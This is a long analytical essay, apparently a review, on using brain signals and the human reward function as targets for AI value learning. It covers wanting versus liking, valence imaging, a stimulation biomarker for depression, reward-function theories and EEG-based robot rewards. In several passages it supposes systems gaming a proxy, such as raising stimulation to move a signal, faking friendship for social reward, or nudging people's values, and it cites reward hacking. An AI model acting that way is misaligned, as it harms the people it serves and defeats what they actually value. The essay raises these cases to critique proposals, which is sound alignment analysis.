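| Intervention | Pursuit of the reward | Enjoyment of the reward |
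|---|---|---|
| **Removing nearly all dopamine (rats)** | Disappears | Normal reactions to sweetness |
| **Electrical stimulation of the dopamine system (rats)** | Intense eating | No increase |
| **Opioid drug in one small part of the accumbens (rats)** | Eating at least doubles | Reactions to sweetness triple |
| **Opioid drug further back in the accumbens (rats)** | Eating at least doubles | Reactions to sweetness weaken |
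| **Dopamine-blocking drugs (people)** | Less desire for more of the food or drug | Ratings of pleasure unchanged |

Berridge calls the process behind pursuit "wanting" and the process behind enjoyment "liking", with quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling. Wanting depends on a large and robust system that uses dopamine. Liking depends on a few "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and, by extrapolation, perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. The hotspots respond to opioids and some other chemicals but not to dopamine. Suppressing one hotspot while stimulating another cancels the extra liking, so they also seem to work only as a group. Raising pleasure would therefore be much harder for a machine than raising desire.

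An experiment with salt shows how wanting can arise before any pleasure. Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The water disgusted them, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, they rushed to it and licked it, although they had never enjoyed the taste it predicted. They would have liked the salt in their new condition, so the wanting was useful. But it came from combining a cue with a bodily state, and a record of past pleasures could not have predicted it.

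In people, wanting and enjoyment can diverge for years. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients who take certain drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities any more than before. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson explain addiction similarly. Repeated use of a drug can make the dopamine system more reactive to cues for it, and this can last for years after the person stops, even if they come to like the drug less. A smoker in this condition would buy more cigarettes even as he enjoyed them less. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, argues that motivation to eat can also grow independently of the pleasure of eating.

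Direct evidence about human pleasure is scarcer, but Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) provide some in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*. They gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and scanned their brains. The drug reduced the pleasure of looking at erotic pictures more than the pleasure of seeing symbols of money. It also reduced activity in several reward-related areas when the reward arrived, but not while people anticipated it. This fits Berridge's account, in which opioids matter to enjoyment itself.

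A rat's tongue movements may be a reflex that reveals nothing about how the rat feels. Berridge accepts that liking in his sense may be unconscious. He cites an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them, then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, with no change in how they rated their mood. But how much people drink is a measure of wanting, so the experiment is better evidence for unconscious wanting than for unconscious pleasure. A hedonist, moreover, cares about pleasure that someone feels. To find out whether a hotspot produces felt pleasure, researchers would have to stimulate it in people and ask them, and then the machine would depend on self-reports again.

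Wanting can be more than compulsion. Many people with schizophrenia, and possibly some with depression, rate ice cream as highly as anyone else while they are eating it but hardly pursue rewards at all. Berridge also describes a man in Germany who, when doctors first switched on an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and who went to see it the next day. Sotala suggests that a value learner should favour liking over wanting. That works well for the gambler, but such a learner would overlook the problem of someone who enjoys rewards when they come and doesn't seek them.

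### Whether pleasantness is one kind of thing

Even if researchers could separate pleasure cleanly from desire, the pleasures of a meal and a concert might still have little in common. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts the "bolt-on view", on which experiences become pleasant by activating a circuit that all pleasures share, with the "dissimilarity view", on which no such circuit exists. The dissimilarity view, if correct, would give a biological basis to the old objection that hamburgers, Shakespeare and water polo please us in different ways.

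Much of the imaging evidence suggests that different pleasures share some of the same brain systems. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuitry, and suggest that the brain has a common currency for them. Economists and neuroscientists have reached a related conclusion by studying choices. Someone deciding between a meal and a concert has to compare them, and the brain could do this by valuing both on one scale. In 2013, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 imaging studies and found that activity in two areas, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, rose with the subjective value of both money and more basic rewards such as food.

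However, a common scale for choice doesn't necessarily measure pleasure. Researchers usually measure subjective value by what people choose or would pay, which is closer to wanting. The Parkinson's patient who can't stop gambling presumably values the next bet highly on this scale.

Kristen Lindquist and colleagues studied feelings themselves in a 2016 meta-analysis of 397 imaging studies with 6,827 participants. They compared three ways the brain might represent valence. A single system might become more active as feelings improve and less active as they get worse. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings might have separate systems, as Olds's findings would suggest. Or the same broad set of regions might take part in both, in different ways on different occasions. The results mostly supported the third possibility, with little sign of any area that responded only to pleasant or only to unpleasant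 feelings.

Individual experiments also find valence spread widely across the brain. In *Neural correlates of up-regulating positive emotions in fMRI*, people rated how they felt while looking at pictures. On trials with higher ratings, activity was higher across medial frontal and subcortical areas and lower in parts of the parietal and lateral frontal cortex. No single region seems to provide a measure of valence that a machine could simply read.

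These findings do not rule out a common code, because brain scans are coarse. One point in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and cells that respond to pleasure could lie beside cells that respond to distress within it. Lindquist and her co-authors limited their conclusion to activity that such scans can measure. Decoders, which are statistical models that learn which pattern of activity across many points goes with which rating, partly overcome this limitation. They can tell pleasant from unpleasant feelings even if average activity is the same for both.

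Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues tried this in 2014 with pictures and tastes. Some brain areas carried a valence code for only one sense. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, they found a code that worked for both, and they could use patterns from some participants to classify what others felt. This is the sort of evidence needed to show that valence is a natural kind, since knowing how the brain responds to a pleasant picture helps predict how it responds to a pleasant taste, even in another person. Results were more mixed for unpleasant feelings in a 2022 study by Marta Čeko and colleagues. Painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and upsetting images shared a pattern, but each also had a pattern of its own.

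The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence is a single natural kind. In his view it is a component of pains, pleasures, emotions, moods and desires, and in all of them it represents things as good or bad in a way that guides action. People can weigh a headache against a party because both come with valence. This argument rests on what valence does, so it does not require one pleasure centre. But it also ties valence closely to motivation. If wanting and liking can occur separately, as Berridge's experiments suggest, Carruthers has to say which of them valence is, or explain how one state can underlie both.

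Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and one of Lindquist's co-authors, made the best-known case against treating emotions as natural kinds in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006). If fear were a natural kind, its racing heart, facial expression and behaviour should reliably occur together, and she argued that they don't. Two instances of fear can differ more than an instance of fear and an instance of anger. She thinks people construct emotions by applying learned concepts to simpler feelings, and concludes that a growling dog almost certainly does not feel anger, because it lacks the concept.

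Imaging studies give her some support. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes an early meta-analysis of 55 studies that linked fear to the amygdala and sadness to the cingulate cortex, but linked both joy and disgust to the basal ganglia. A later analysis of 106 studies only partly confirmed these results.

Barrett's argument is a weaker objection to targeting valence than to targeting particular emotions, because she treats feeling pleasant or unpleasant as one of the basic ingredients from which people construct emotions. If she is right, a system told to maximise joy or contentment would have to learn a category that differs between cultures and perhaps between people. It would have a better chance of finding something real if it were told to raise valence. But present evidence suggests that it would find a pattern spread over much of the brain, which researchers would still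 have identified by asking people how they felt.

### A brain signal of lasting recovery

Pleasure and desire can change within seconds of switching on a current, but some effects of stimulation take months. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver continuous pulses to a chosen site. For severe depression, one such site is the subcallosal cingulate, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a response in two stages, in which patients' negative mood and slowness lift quickly when the current first comes on, and then their symptoms improve gradually over weeks or months. However, Crowell, Garlow and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, found that patients predictably rated themselves worse for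 a time before their recovery stabilised.

A psychiatrist whose patient has a bad week therefore has to decide whether it is a relapse. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a brain signal that could help. They treated ten people whose depression had resisted other treatments, using a device that delivered current and recorded electrical activity at the stimulation site. Over 24 weeks of stimulation, the patients' average score on the Hamilton scale, a standard clinical rating of depression, fell from 22.3 before surgery to 7.3. Nine patients' scores fell by more than half, and seven scored below 8, which counts as remission.

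Only six patients had usable recordings. One relapsed, so the researchers set that patient's data aside and built the signal from the other five. They measured the strength of brain activity in different frequency bands while the stimulation was briefly off. They then trained a neural network to distinguish recordings made in the first four weeks, when all five were still ill, from those made in the last four, when all five had recovered. Finally, they used another model to compress the differences the network relied on into a single number, which is high when the brain looks ill and low when it looks well.

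When the researchers trained the network on four patients and tested it on the fifth, it scored an average of 0.87 on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that, given a random "ill" recording and a random "recovered" one, the network would rate the first as more ill about 87% of the time. The single number also agreed with the clinical ratings in more than 90% of weeks.

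In all five patients, one component of the signal, low beta activity (13 to 20 cycles per second), was lower during the first month of stimulation than in the week before it began. By the last month it had risen above that starting level in all five. A system that judged the treatment by the early drop and tried to deepen it would have pushed the brain away from the state that went with lasting recovery.

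The statistical evidence is weak with so few people. The reported p-value of 0.031 is 1/2⁵, the chance that five patients would all change in the same direction by luck, and it is the smallest value this test can give for five people. All the "ill" recordings also came before all the "recovered" ones, so the network might have learned to detect something else that changes with time, such as the brain's adjustment to the implant.

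The patient who relapsed provides a partial check on this, because that person began the 24 weeks well and became ill later. The signal also went from well to ill, crossing into the ill range in week 12, five weeks before the clinical ratings did. Over the whole period it matched the ratings 75% of the time. In another patient, the signal indicated recovery well before the ratings did, and the psychiatrist attributed the gap in the notes to anxiety, without a change in the core symptoms of depression. Both cases suggest that the signal tracks something more stable than mood, but there are only two, and the researchers analysed them only afterwards.

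The researchers also trained models on videos of the patients' faces. These models distinguished illness from recovery, and each patient's face changed in close to the same week as the brain signal. But the researchers had to train a separate face model for every patient, whereas one brain model worked for all five. The smile recogniser in Hibbard's proposal was based on the assumption that one set of expressions would work for everyone.

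Other research also suggests that slow changes differ from fast ones. *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder* followed nine patients with electrodes at another site. After a year of treatment, the connections between several brain areas had changed in strength. Those connections did not differ between periods with the current on and periods with it off, although a more detailed analysis found effects centred on a different region. *Whole brain network effects of subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation* scanned 22 patients and found that, over months of stimulation, the brains of patients who recovered diverged from those of patients who did not.

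It is less certain that the stimulation itself causes the recovery. All ten of Alagapan's patients knew they were receiving it, and the study had no comparison group. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published an earlier randomised trial of the same site in 2017. After six months, 20% of patients receiving stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of those whose implanted device was switched off. After two years, by which time everyone was receiving stimulation, about half had responded. The later improvement could mean that six months was too short, or that people improved for other reasons. In 2024 the device maker Abbott began a new randomised trial, which should be a better test.

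Researchers have looked for other signs of recovery. *Cortical signatures of sleep are altered following effective deep brain stimulation* (van Rheede, Alagapan and colleagues, 2024) reported changes in brain activity during sleep. *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy* (Cui, Mocchi and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological measure, the tendency to interpret emotional material negatively.

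If the signal holds up, it will show that a target inside the brain can reflect a person's condition over weeks rather than moments. Alagapan and colleagues counted a patient as stably recovered only after at least two weeks of response with no later loss of it, so no single reading could show that someone had recovered. Their definition also relied on a clinicians' rating scale that covers sleep, work and interest in activities as well as mood. The brain signal is evidence of recovery in that broader sense. Making the signal itself the goal would be risky, because a machine rewarded for a healthy reading could keep raising the voltage whether or not the patient was getting better. After eight increases in voltage, the signal moved towards the healthy range within a week, while the patients' depression scores showed no consistent change. The researchers think this is because the signal responds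 early to treatment. But in the patient who relapsed, the improvement in the signal did not last until the third increase.

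## The brain's reward function as the target

A reading from someone's brain may show how they are doing now, but not how they came to care about their work or their friends. One theory traces these concerns to a reward function, an innate assignment of value to stimuli such as food and injury, from which a person learns the rest of their values. If the theory is right, a value learner could aim at the few inborn rewards instead of cataloguing thousands of separate wants.

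Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, asks whether this would be a good idea. He starts from a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI agents should learn what individual people value and base their objectives on it. But people value things in several ways, so a designer has to specify which of these the agent should learn. Butlin distinguishes four ways, which the smoker can illustrate.

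| Way of valuing | Butlin's examples | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices** | Dispositions to choose one thing over another | He buys a packet every morning |
| **Evaluative attitudes** | Desires, intentions, beliefs about what is good | He thinks he should quit |
| **Representations below the level of the whole person** | The values that the brain's learning systems give to actions and outcomes | His brain rates the corner shop highly after years of buying there |
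| **Dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable** | Dispositions to take pleasure, reward functions | He has an inborn readiness to find food and company rewarding |

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent learns by trial and error to obtain reward. A reward function r gives a number to each state the agent can be in. A value function V gives the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, given how it usually behaves. When one state reliably leads to the next,

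V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a man has just moved into his first flat. He shops for food, cooks it and eats it. He dislikes shopping (−1), is indifferent to cooking (0) and finds eating very rewarding (+10). He doesn't yet know what any of these activities is worth, so his estimates all start at zero. Each time he passes through a state, he moves his estimate for it halfway towards the reward he gets there plus γ times his current estimate for the next state, where γ is 0.9.

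| | Reward | Value after 1 evening | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| **Cooking** | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| **Eating** | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

The value spreads backwards from the meal. By the third evening he values shopping slightly, although it is still unrewarding. If his cooker broke for good, so that shopping and cooking no longer led to dinner, he would gradually stop valuing them, but his reward function would stay the same.

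This is why Butlin says the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values. In a normal human reward function, food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friends, and what they learn depends on their circumstances. Learnt values also affect later learning, so Butlin specifies that the reward function is innate. For example, a man who has learnt to value cooking may then come to value a cookery course, but that does not make cooking one of his innate rewards.

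In the standard theory, rewards provide the feedback from which an agent learns, and the best behaviour is whatever maximises reward. When Butlin applies the theory to people, he keeps only the idea about learning. This leaves open whether people would benefit from having as much reward as possible.

A system that served the man in the flat would act differently depending on whether it aimed at reward or value. If it aimed at his rewards, it would bring him dinner. If it tried to keep him in states that his brain had learnt to value, it might keep him at the stove, because his brain would rate cooking at 9 even when no dinner followed, until it corrected the estimate.

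### Whether a high-reward life would be good

Butlin counts a set of values as a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. To apply this test without settling on one theory of well-being, he uses a list of goods that objective list theorists defend. The list includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and what he calls perfectionist goods, such as knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. He is also wary of any target that would give a high score to a life of direct brain stimulation or simulated experience, like life in Nozick's experience machine.

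The reward function does better on this test than its basic rewards, such as food and sex, might suggest. If people can get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships, Butlin says, a high-reward life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering, and would presumably be happy. The perfectionist goods seem the most likely to be missing. But psychologists have long argued that people are motivated to explore, play and learn for the sake of these activities, and some computer scientists explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities, and other rewards might account for achievement.

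Sotala describes simulations by Satinder Singh and colleagues that suggest why evolution might have made learning rewarding. In the first half of their lives, the simulated agents could do nothing useful for survival or reproduction. The most successful reward function rewarded them for practising simple skills during this "childhood", because they needed those skills for more complicated tasks later. The simulations show that such a reward would be useful, but not that people have it.

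The case for friendship is weaker, because Butlin only supposes that high social reward requires real friends. A brain has to recognise company from faces, voices and touch, so a good enough imitation might produce the same reward. Similarly, someone could get the reward for learning for decades by making steady progress on puzzles that a machine kept just hard enough, and learn almost nothing about anything else. Virtue is also on the list of goods, and it is hard to think of an innate reward that would ensure it.

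These gaps are unsurprising if evolution shaped the reward function. In the model that Sotala borrows from Singh and colleagues, the best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments an agent might face. Friendship and social reward may have occurred together in the environments where people evolved, when nothing could imitate a friend. A capable AI system told to maximise reward would have a strong incentive to create environments where people got social reward without friendship.

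### Where the reward comes from

Butlin also has three doubts about whether the theory fits people well enough to provide a target. The first is about where the agent ends and its environment begins. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the agent, like the score in a video game. But an animal receives no such signal from the world when it eats. Its brain has to judge how rewarding the situation is from what it perceives, then generate the signal itself. Andrew Barto, a founder of the field, concludes that the agent in the theory corresponds to a small decision-maker inside the mind, whose environment includes the rest of the brain. An electrode that set off the reward signal would change that environment just as food does, so a life of brain stimulation could be very high in reward.

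A designer could try to avoid this by scoring stimuli instead of signals. Dinner would then score 10 and an electrode would score zero, however strong the signal it produced. This fits Butlin's definition, which concerns how people are disposed to treat stimuli. But it does not rule out the experience machine, which supplies the sight and taste of a dinner without the dinner. To rule that out, the designer would have to score the dinner itself, and if a brain can't tell a real dinner from a perfect imitation, its reward function can't rank one above the other.

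AI developers call this kind of problem reward hacking, in which a system earns reward for behaviour its programmers did not want. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a boat in a computer game that gets a high score in an undesired way. A system that maximised a person's reward function could similarly earn reward on the person's behalf in a way the person never chose.

Butlin's second doubt is about how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, then any very pleasurable life is a high-reward life, including one in the experience machine. If pleasure is a signal of reward, it might sometimes occur without reward. If pleasure is only one kind of reward, a life could be full of pleasure and still lack the other kinds. The experiments that separate wanting from liking make it harder to defend the view that pleasure is reward, but they do not settle which of the other two views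 is right.

The third doubt is whether people have a single reward function. Researchers widely accept that the brain uses several systems to learn values, and these could have different reward functions. Suppose one system scores a quiet life 4 and an exciting life 8, while another scores the quiet life 5 and the exciting life 2. With equal weights, the exciting life wins 10 to 9. If the second system counts double, the quiet life wins 14 to 12. The way the brain combines its systems might determine the weights, but if it combines them differently on different occasions, the designer has to choose the weights.

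Some psychologists even doubt that reinforcement learning is a good model of human choice, in which case there may be no reward function to find. In the discussion of *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, one participant holds that the brain is a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Another thinks that people learn even the function they use to judge outcomes, partly through social pressure and partly through reasoning, and that this function sometimes becomes resistant to change. If the second view is right, an AI that looked for a fixed inborn function would miss much of what people now value.

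### Values as learnt concepts

Sotala suggests that human values are learnt concepts. Each concept groups together situations in which a person has received reward before, and the person comes to value it for its own sake. The brain may store its value function at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. The man in the flat would have a concept of home cooking, and thinking of it would feel good.

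Sotala supports the first part of this with DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. As the program learned Space Invaders, it came to represent screens with similar prospects of reward as close together even when they looked different, and screens with different prospects as further apart even when they looked alike. He thinks people form concepts in a similar way. For the second part, he points to how feelings spread backwards from their source, as value spread backwards from the meal. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one.

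This definition could help a system apply old values to new situations. For example, American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A record of preferences would include the old rule but not the reasons for it. A system that knew why people cared about owning land could have worked out that planes high overhead took little from them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that a system can solve it by inferring some of a person's values from their other values as well as their behaviour.

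Sotala sketches how a value learner might work. It first learns what a particular person finds rewarding, then maps the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and uses the map to rank possible outcomes. When it is unsure about an unfamiliar outcome, it estimates how much reward the person would receive from living in it, and so how much they would come to value it.

The last step allows the electrode again, since someone who had lived with rewarding stimulation for a year would probably have come to value it. As a safeguard, Sotala would also judge the system's own actions by the person's values, so the system may not rewrite someone's brain unless their values permit it. This would protect most people, but it relies on how they feel now about the plan and ignores the reward they would get from it. Sotala also allows the system to nudge people towards values that are easier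 to satisfy, if their present values permit it. Each nudge could then change the values used to judge the next one, and someone might end up with values far from any they would originally have agreed to.

Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. For example, it can represent a smoker's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a smoker, but it does not explain why he smokes anyway.

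Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that values depend much less on primary rewards, which are inborn ones such as food and warmth. In his account, primary rewards guide people strongly while they are hungry or cold, but provide little guidance once those needs are met. People then tend to fall back on an idea of what they should do, which comes mostly from their culture. They learn concepts such as honesty or loyalty largely from language, as part of learning to predict what others will say and do. A separate process attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, which the brain can then use to generate its own rewards.

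Millidge's and Butlin's accounts differ on why a woman might fast for religious reasons. Her primary rewards favour eating, and on Millidge's account her commitment to fasting may owe almost nothing to them. Butlin could reply that she learnt to value fasting because it brought approval, and that approval is an innate social reward. Both explanations are plausible, though Millidge acknowledges that the first is speculative. But even if Butlin's is correct, a system that aimed at her reward function could disregard her commitment to fasting by feeding her and giving her the approval in some other way.

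Learnt concepts are a less stable target than innate rewards. Millidge argues that when people repeatedly encounter two ideas together, their feelings about one can spread to the other, even if the two have no logical connection. He thinks this is how much propaganda works, and why people's opinions on unrelated political questions tend to correlate. A system that aimed to satisfy values based on these associations could do so easily by changing the associations.

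### Prediction error and the heroin objection

Another proposal is that something simpler underlies both rewards and concepts. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* sets out the theory that the brain continually tries to reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it receives. If a brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C but receives signals that indicate 35 °C, it can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by making the person put on a coat.

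One writer on AI alignment has proposed grounding human values in the brain's prediction errors. In the proposal, the brain consists of many layers of simple control systems, somewhat like thermostats. Each sends a positive signal when its prediction error is small and a negative one when the error is large, and "good" and "bad" are people's names for how these signals feel. This appeals as an approach to value learning because an AI would have to infer very little. It could in principle measure the activity of neurons directly instead of guessing at hidden values from people's behaviour.

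The best-known objection is that someone who wanted only to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room. Supporters answer that evolution has fixed some of the predictions. A hungry brain keeps predicting food, so the person in the dark room gets more and more uncomfortable until they leave to eat. This answer works, but the theory loses much of its simplicity. One critic pointed out that a prediction that never changes to fit the facts is really a goal. The theory's originator agreed that he could speak of set points instead, like the temperature on a thermostat. The theory then needs a list of set points, which is close to what a reward function already provides.

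A second objection comes from the study of artificial agents, which often learn better when given extra reward for entering states they cannot predict. If evolution produced the same mechanism in people, they should seek out some surprises, and they do appear to enjoy variety. The idea that progress in learning is rewarding supports the same objection, since someone who can already predict everything around them has nothing left to learn.

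*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (Millidge, 2022) disputes the related argument that AI systems would be safer if their goals were expressed as minimising prediction error. An agent that predicts and copies average human behaviour might be safe, but it would add little because there are already plenty of average humans. The danger comes from agents that can have any goal, because almost none of the possible goals would be friendly to people. Describing goals as predictions does not remove that freedom, since a designer still has to decide what the agent should predict.

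The objection that matters most for choosing a target came from a critic of the grounding proposal, who argued that people mostly want things to happen in the world, not to have a certain brain state. A system that defines what people want by their brain states also needs a rule against producing those states directly. It would have to learn which changes in the world count as the normal conditions for applying its measure, or it would conclude that everyone wants heroin. Those conditions would depend on what people value, and the system would probably have to learn them partly from behaviour. The proposal would then still rely on the value judgements that the measurement was meant to replace.

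The author answered that people's objections to heroin are also in their brains. If brains work by minimising prediction error, the wish not to be an addict is one more prediction error, and a complete measurement would include it along with everything else people care about. He admitted that this might take a lot of computation. He also had no method for building an AI system that planned much better than people and left out none of their values.

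He is right that a complete description of the brain would include the wish not to be an addict. But a wish in someone's brain can be about something outside it. For example, a father might be worried because his daughter has not come home. His worry is a state of his brain, and he would feel relieved if someone falsely told him that she was safe. On the prediction-error measure, the lie would work as well as her return, as long as he never found out. A system could avoid this mistake only by working out what his worry is about and then checking on the daughter. The critic similarly recommended using knowledge of the brain indirectly, to find out what its states refer to.

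### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that rewards are evidence from which people learn what they value. They begin with ordinary remarks, such as when someone says they thought they wanted something but found it disappointing. People who say this seem to have beliefs about their own values and to change them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people revise these beliefs in response to reward, much as they revise other beliefs in response to evidence.

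Their example is a man who eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. He enjoys the taste, so he concludes that escamoles are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When he learns that they are very healthy, he raises it again because he already values health, though he feels no new reward. Here he infers one value from another, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* recommends. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at putting any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, so he partly reverses its effect on his estimate.

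Bayes' rule shows how the last step works. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.3 that eating escamoles really goes against his values. He thinks he would feel disgust with probability 0.9 if it did, and 0.1 if it did not. When he feels disgust, the probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Then he remembers his reflex about insects, and decides that he would have felt disgust with probability 0.6 even if escamoles were compatible with his values. Replacing 0.1 with 0.6 lowers the probability that they conflict with his values to about 0.39. Statisticians call this explaining away, because a second possible cause of the disgust makes the first less likely.

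The same reasoning deals well with electrodes and heroin. If someone knows that a current caused their feeling of reward, the feeling is poor evidence that they value whatever they were doing at the time. A value learner that reasoned this way would have no reason to produce the feeling, because reward would no longer be its target. It would also matter less whether the brain has one reward system or several, because the learner could use evidence from each, even the unreliable ones, as long as it had some idea of how reliable each was.

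It is harder to say what the evidence is about. Wentworth and Lorell say that values are a high-level structure in a person's mind, distinct from stated preferences, revealed preferences and momentary bliss. *What is the alignment problem* concedes that it is easier to list things that are not human values than to say what they are. The man can discount his disgust only because he already counts an inborn aversion to insects as separate from his values. But his enjoyment of the taste presumably has inborn causes too, and he treats that enjoyment as good evidence. He cannot tell from the feelings alone which of the two to trust. He needs a view about which causes of reward reveal his values, and a value learner would need one too. Under this proposal, the designer therefore still has to choose a standard, and does so when setting the probabilities.

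There may also be less hidden structure to discover than the proposal assumes. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a person who pursued something for years and now thinks it was "more a social script than my own values". If Millidge is right, most people's values began as something like a social script, and the person may have swapped one script for another without discovering anything. Someone who finds a new food disappointing has probably learned a fact about themselves, but someone who gives up a career or a religion may partly be deciding what to value. A system that treated every such change as a discovery could mistake its own influence for evidence about the person's values, particularly if it controlled many of the person's rewards.

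## Training agents on signals read from the brain

If rewards are evidence of what someone values, a machine might collect that evidence directly from the person's brain. Several laboratories have built simple versions of this. Sensors record a person's brain activity while they watch or steer a robot or a game character, a computer converts the recording into a number, and the agent learns from that number as it would from any other reward. The approach is appealing partly because writing a good reward function by hand can take expert knowledge of both the task and its environment, as the 2022 review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* notes.

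Researchers have mainly used two signals. One is the error-related potential, a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices a mistake. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it within a fraction of a second through electrodes on the scalp. The other is a change in blood oxygenation, which functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures by shining infrared light through the forehead. This change lags several seconds behind the brain activity that causes it.

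### From a noticed mistake to a reward

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) taught a robot arm what people's hand gestures meant, using EEG as the only source of reward. Seven people controlled a simulated arm and seven controlled a real one. Each person first wore a 64-electrode cap and watched the arm make pre-programmed movements, one in nine of which went the wrong way. Knowing which movements were wrong, the researchers labelled each stretch of EEG as "error" or "no error" and used these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into the same two groups.

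The participants then began to gesture. After each movement of the arm, the classifier examined two overlapping windows of EEG, each 0.7 seconds long. If it found no error in either window, the robot received a reward of 1, and otherwise it received 0. The learning algorithm used these rewards to estimate how well each movement suited each gesture. It added a bonus to estimates that were still uncertain and chose the movement with the highest total.

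The classifier's balanced accuracy was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong movements it detected and the share of right movements it accepted, so a classifier that always answered "no error" would score only 50%. With the real arm, the classifier detected every wrong movement for five participants but only 50% and 57% for the other two. The robot still chose correctly at least 88% of the time for every participant, but it was helped by the researchers' pre-training, which used perfect feedback on another person's gestures.

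In that experiment, the classifier was given the start time of each movement. Errors are harder to detect while a robot moves continuously, because the person might notice a problem at any moment. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues studied this in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), with 13 people and a robot arm that had to avoid obstacles such as a wine glass. Participants let go of a joystick when the arm seemed likely to pass too close to an obstacle, and the researchers used the moment of release to label the EEG. Their classifier was 83% accurate when they gave it the right half-second to examine, but only 70% accurate when it ran continuously.

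The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. They weighted each path the arm had taken by 1 minus the estimated probability of an error signal, so paths that had alarmed the person counted less. From fewer than five demonstrations, the system learned how much room each person wanted the arm to leave. *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* found that people differed in how they weighed comfort against energy efficiency, and that the decoded signals reproduced each person's weighting. This is the best evidence that error signals can reveal a personal preference as well as an obvious mistake, though the preference is only about a few centimetres of clearance.

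*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used the error probability at every step of a longer task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past several obstacles. The arm's reward combined 1 minus the error probability with ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions. By the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with only the ordinary rewards and penalties never succeeded, and one with an additional hand-designed reward for staying near an ideal path succeeded in 54%. The paper calls 39% comparable to 54%, which seems generous, though success rates varied a lot between runs. Kim's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports that the arm learned faster when the brain signal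 had more weight.

However, the researchers replayed EEG from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm itself. Those recordings carry information about the arm only if someone matches them to its movements. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but not what a person would have thought of the arm. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a 2026 review that found 13 relevant articles, reports that even the studies with live feedback have stayed in the laboratory.

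### What decoding errors do to the reward

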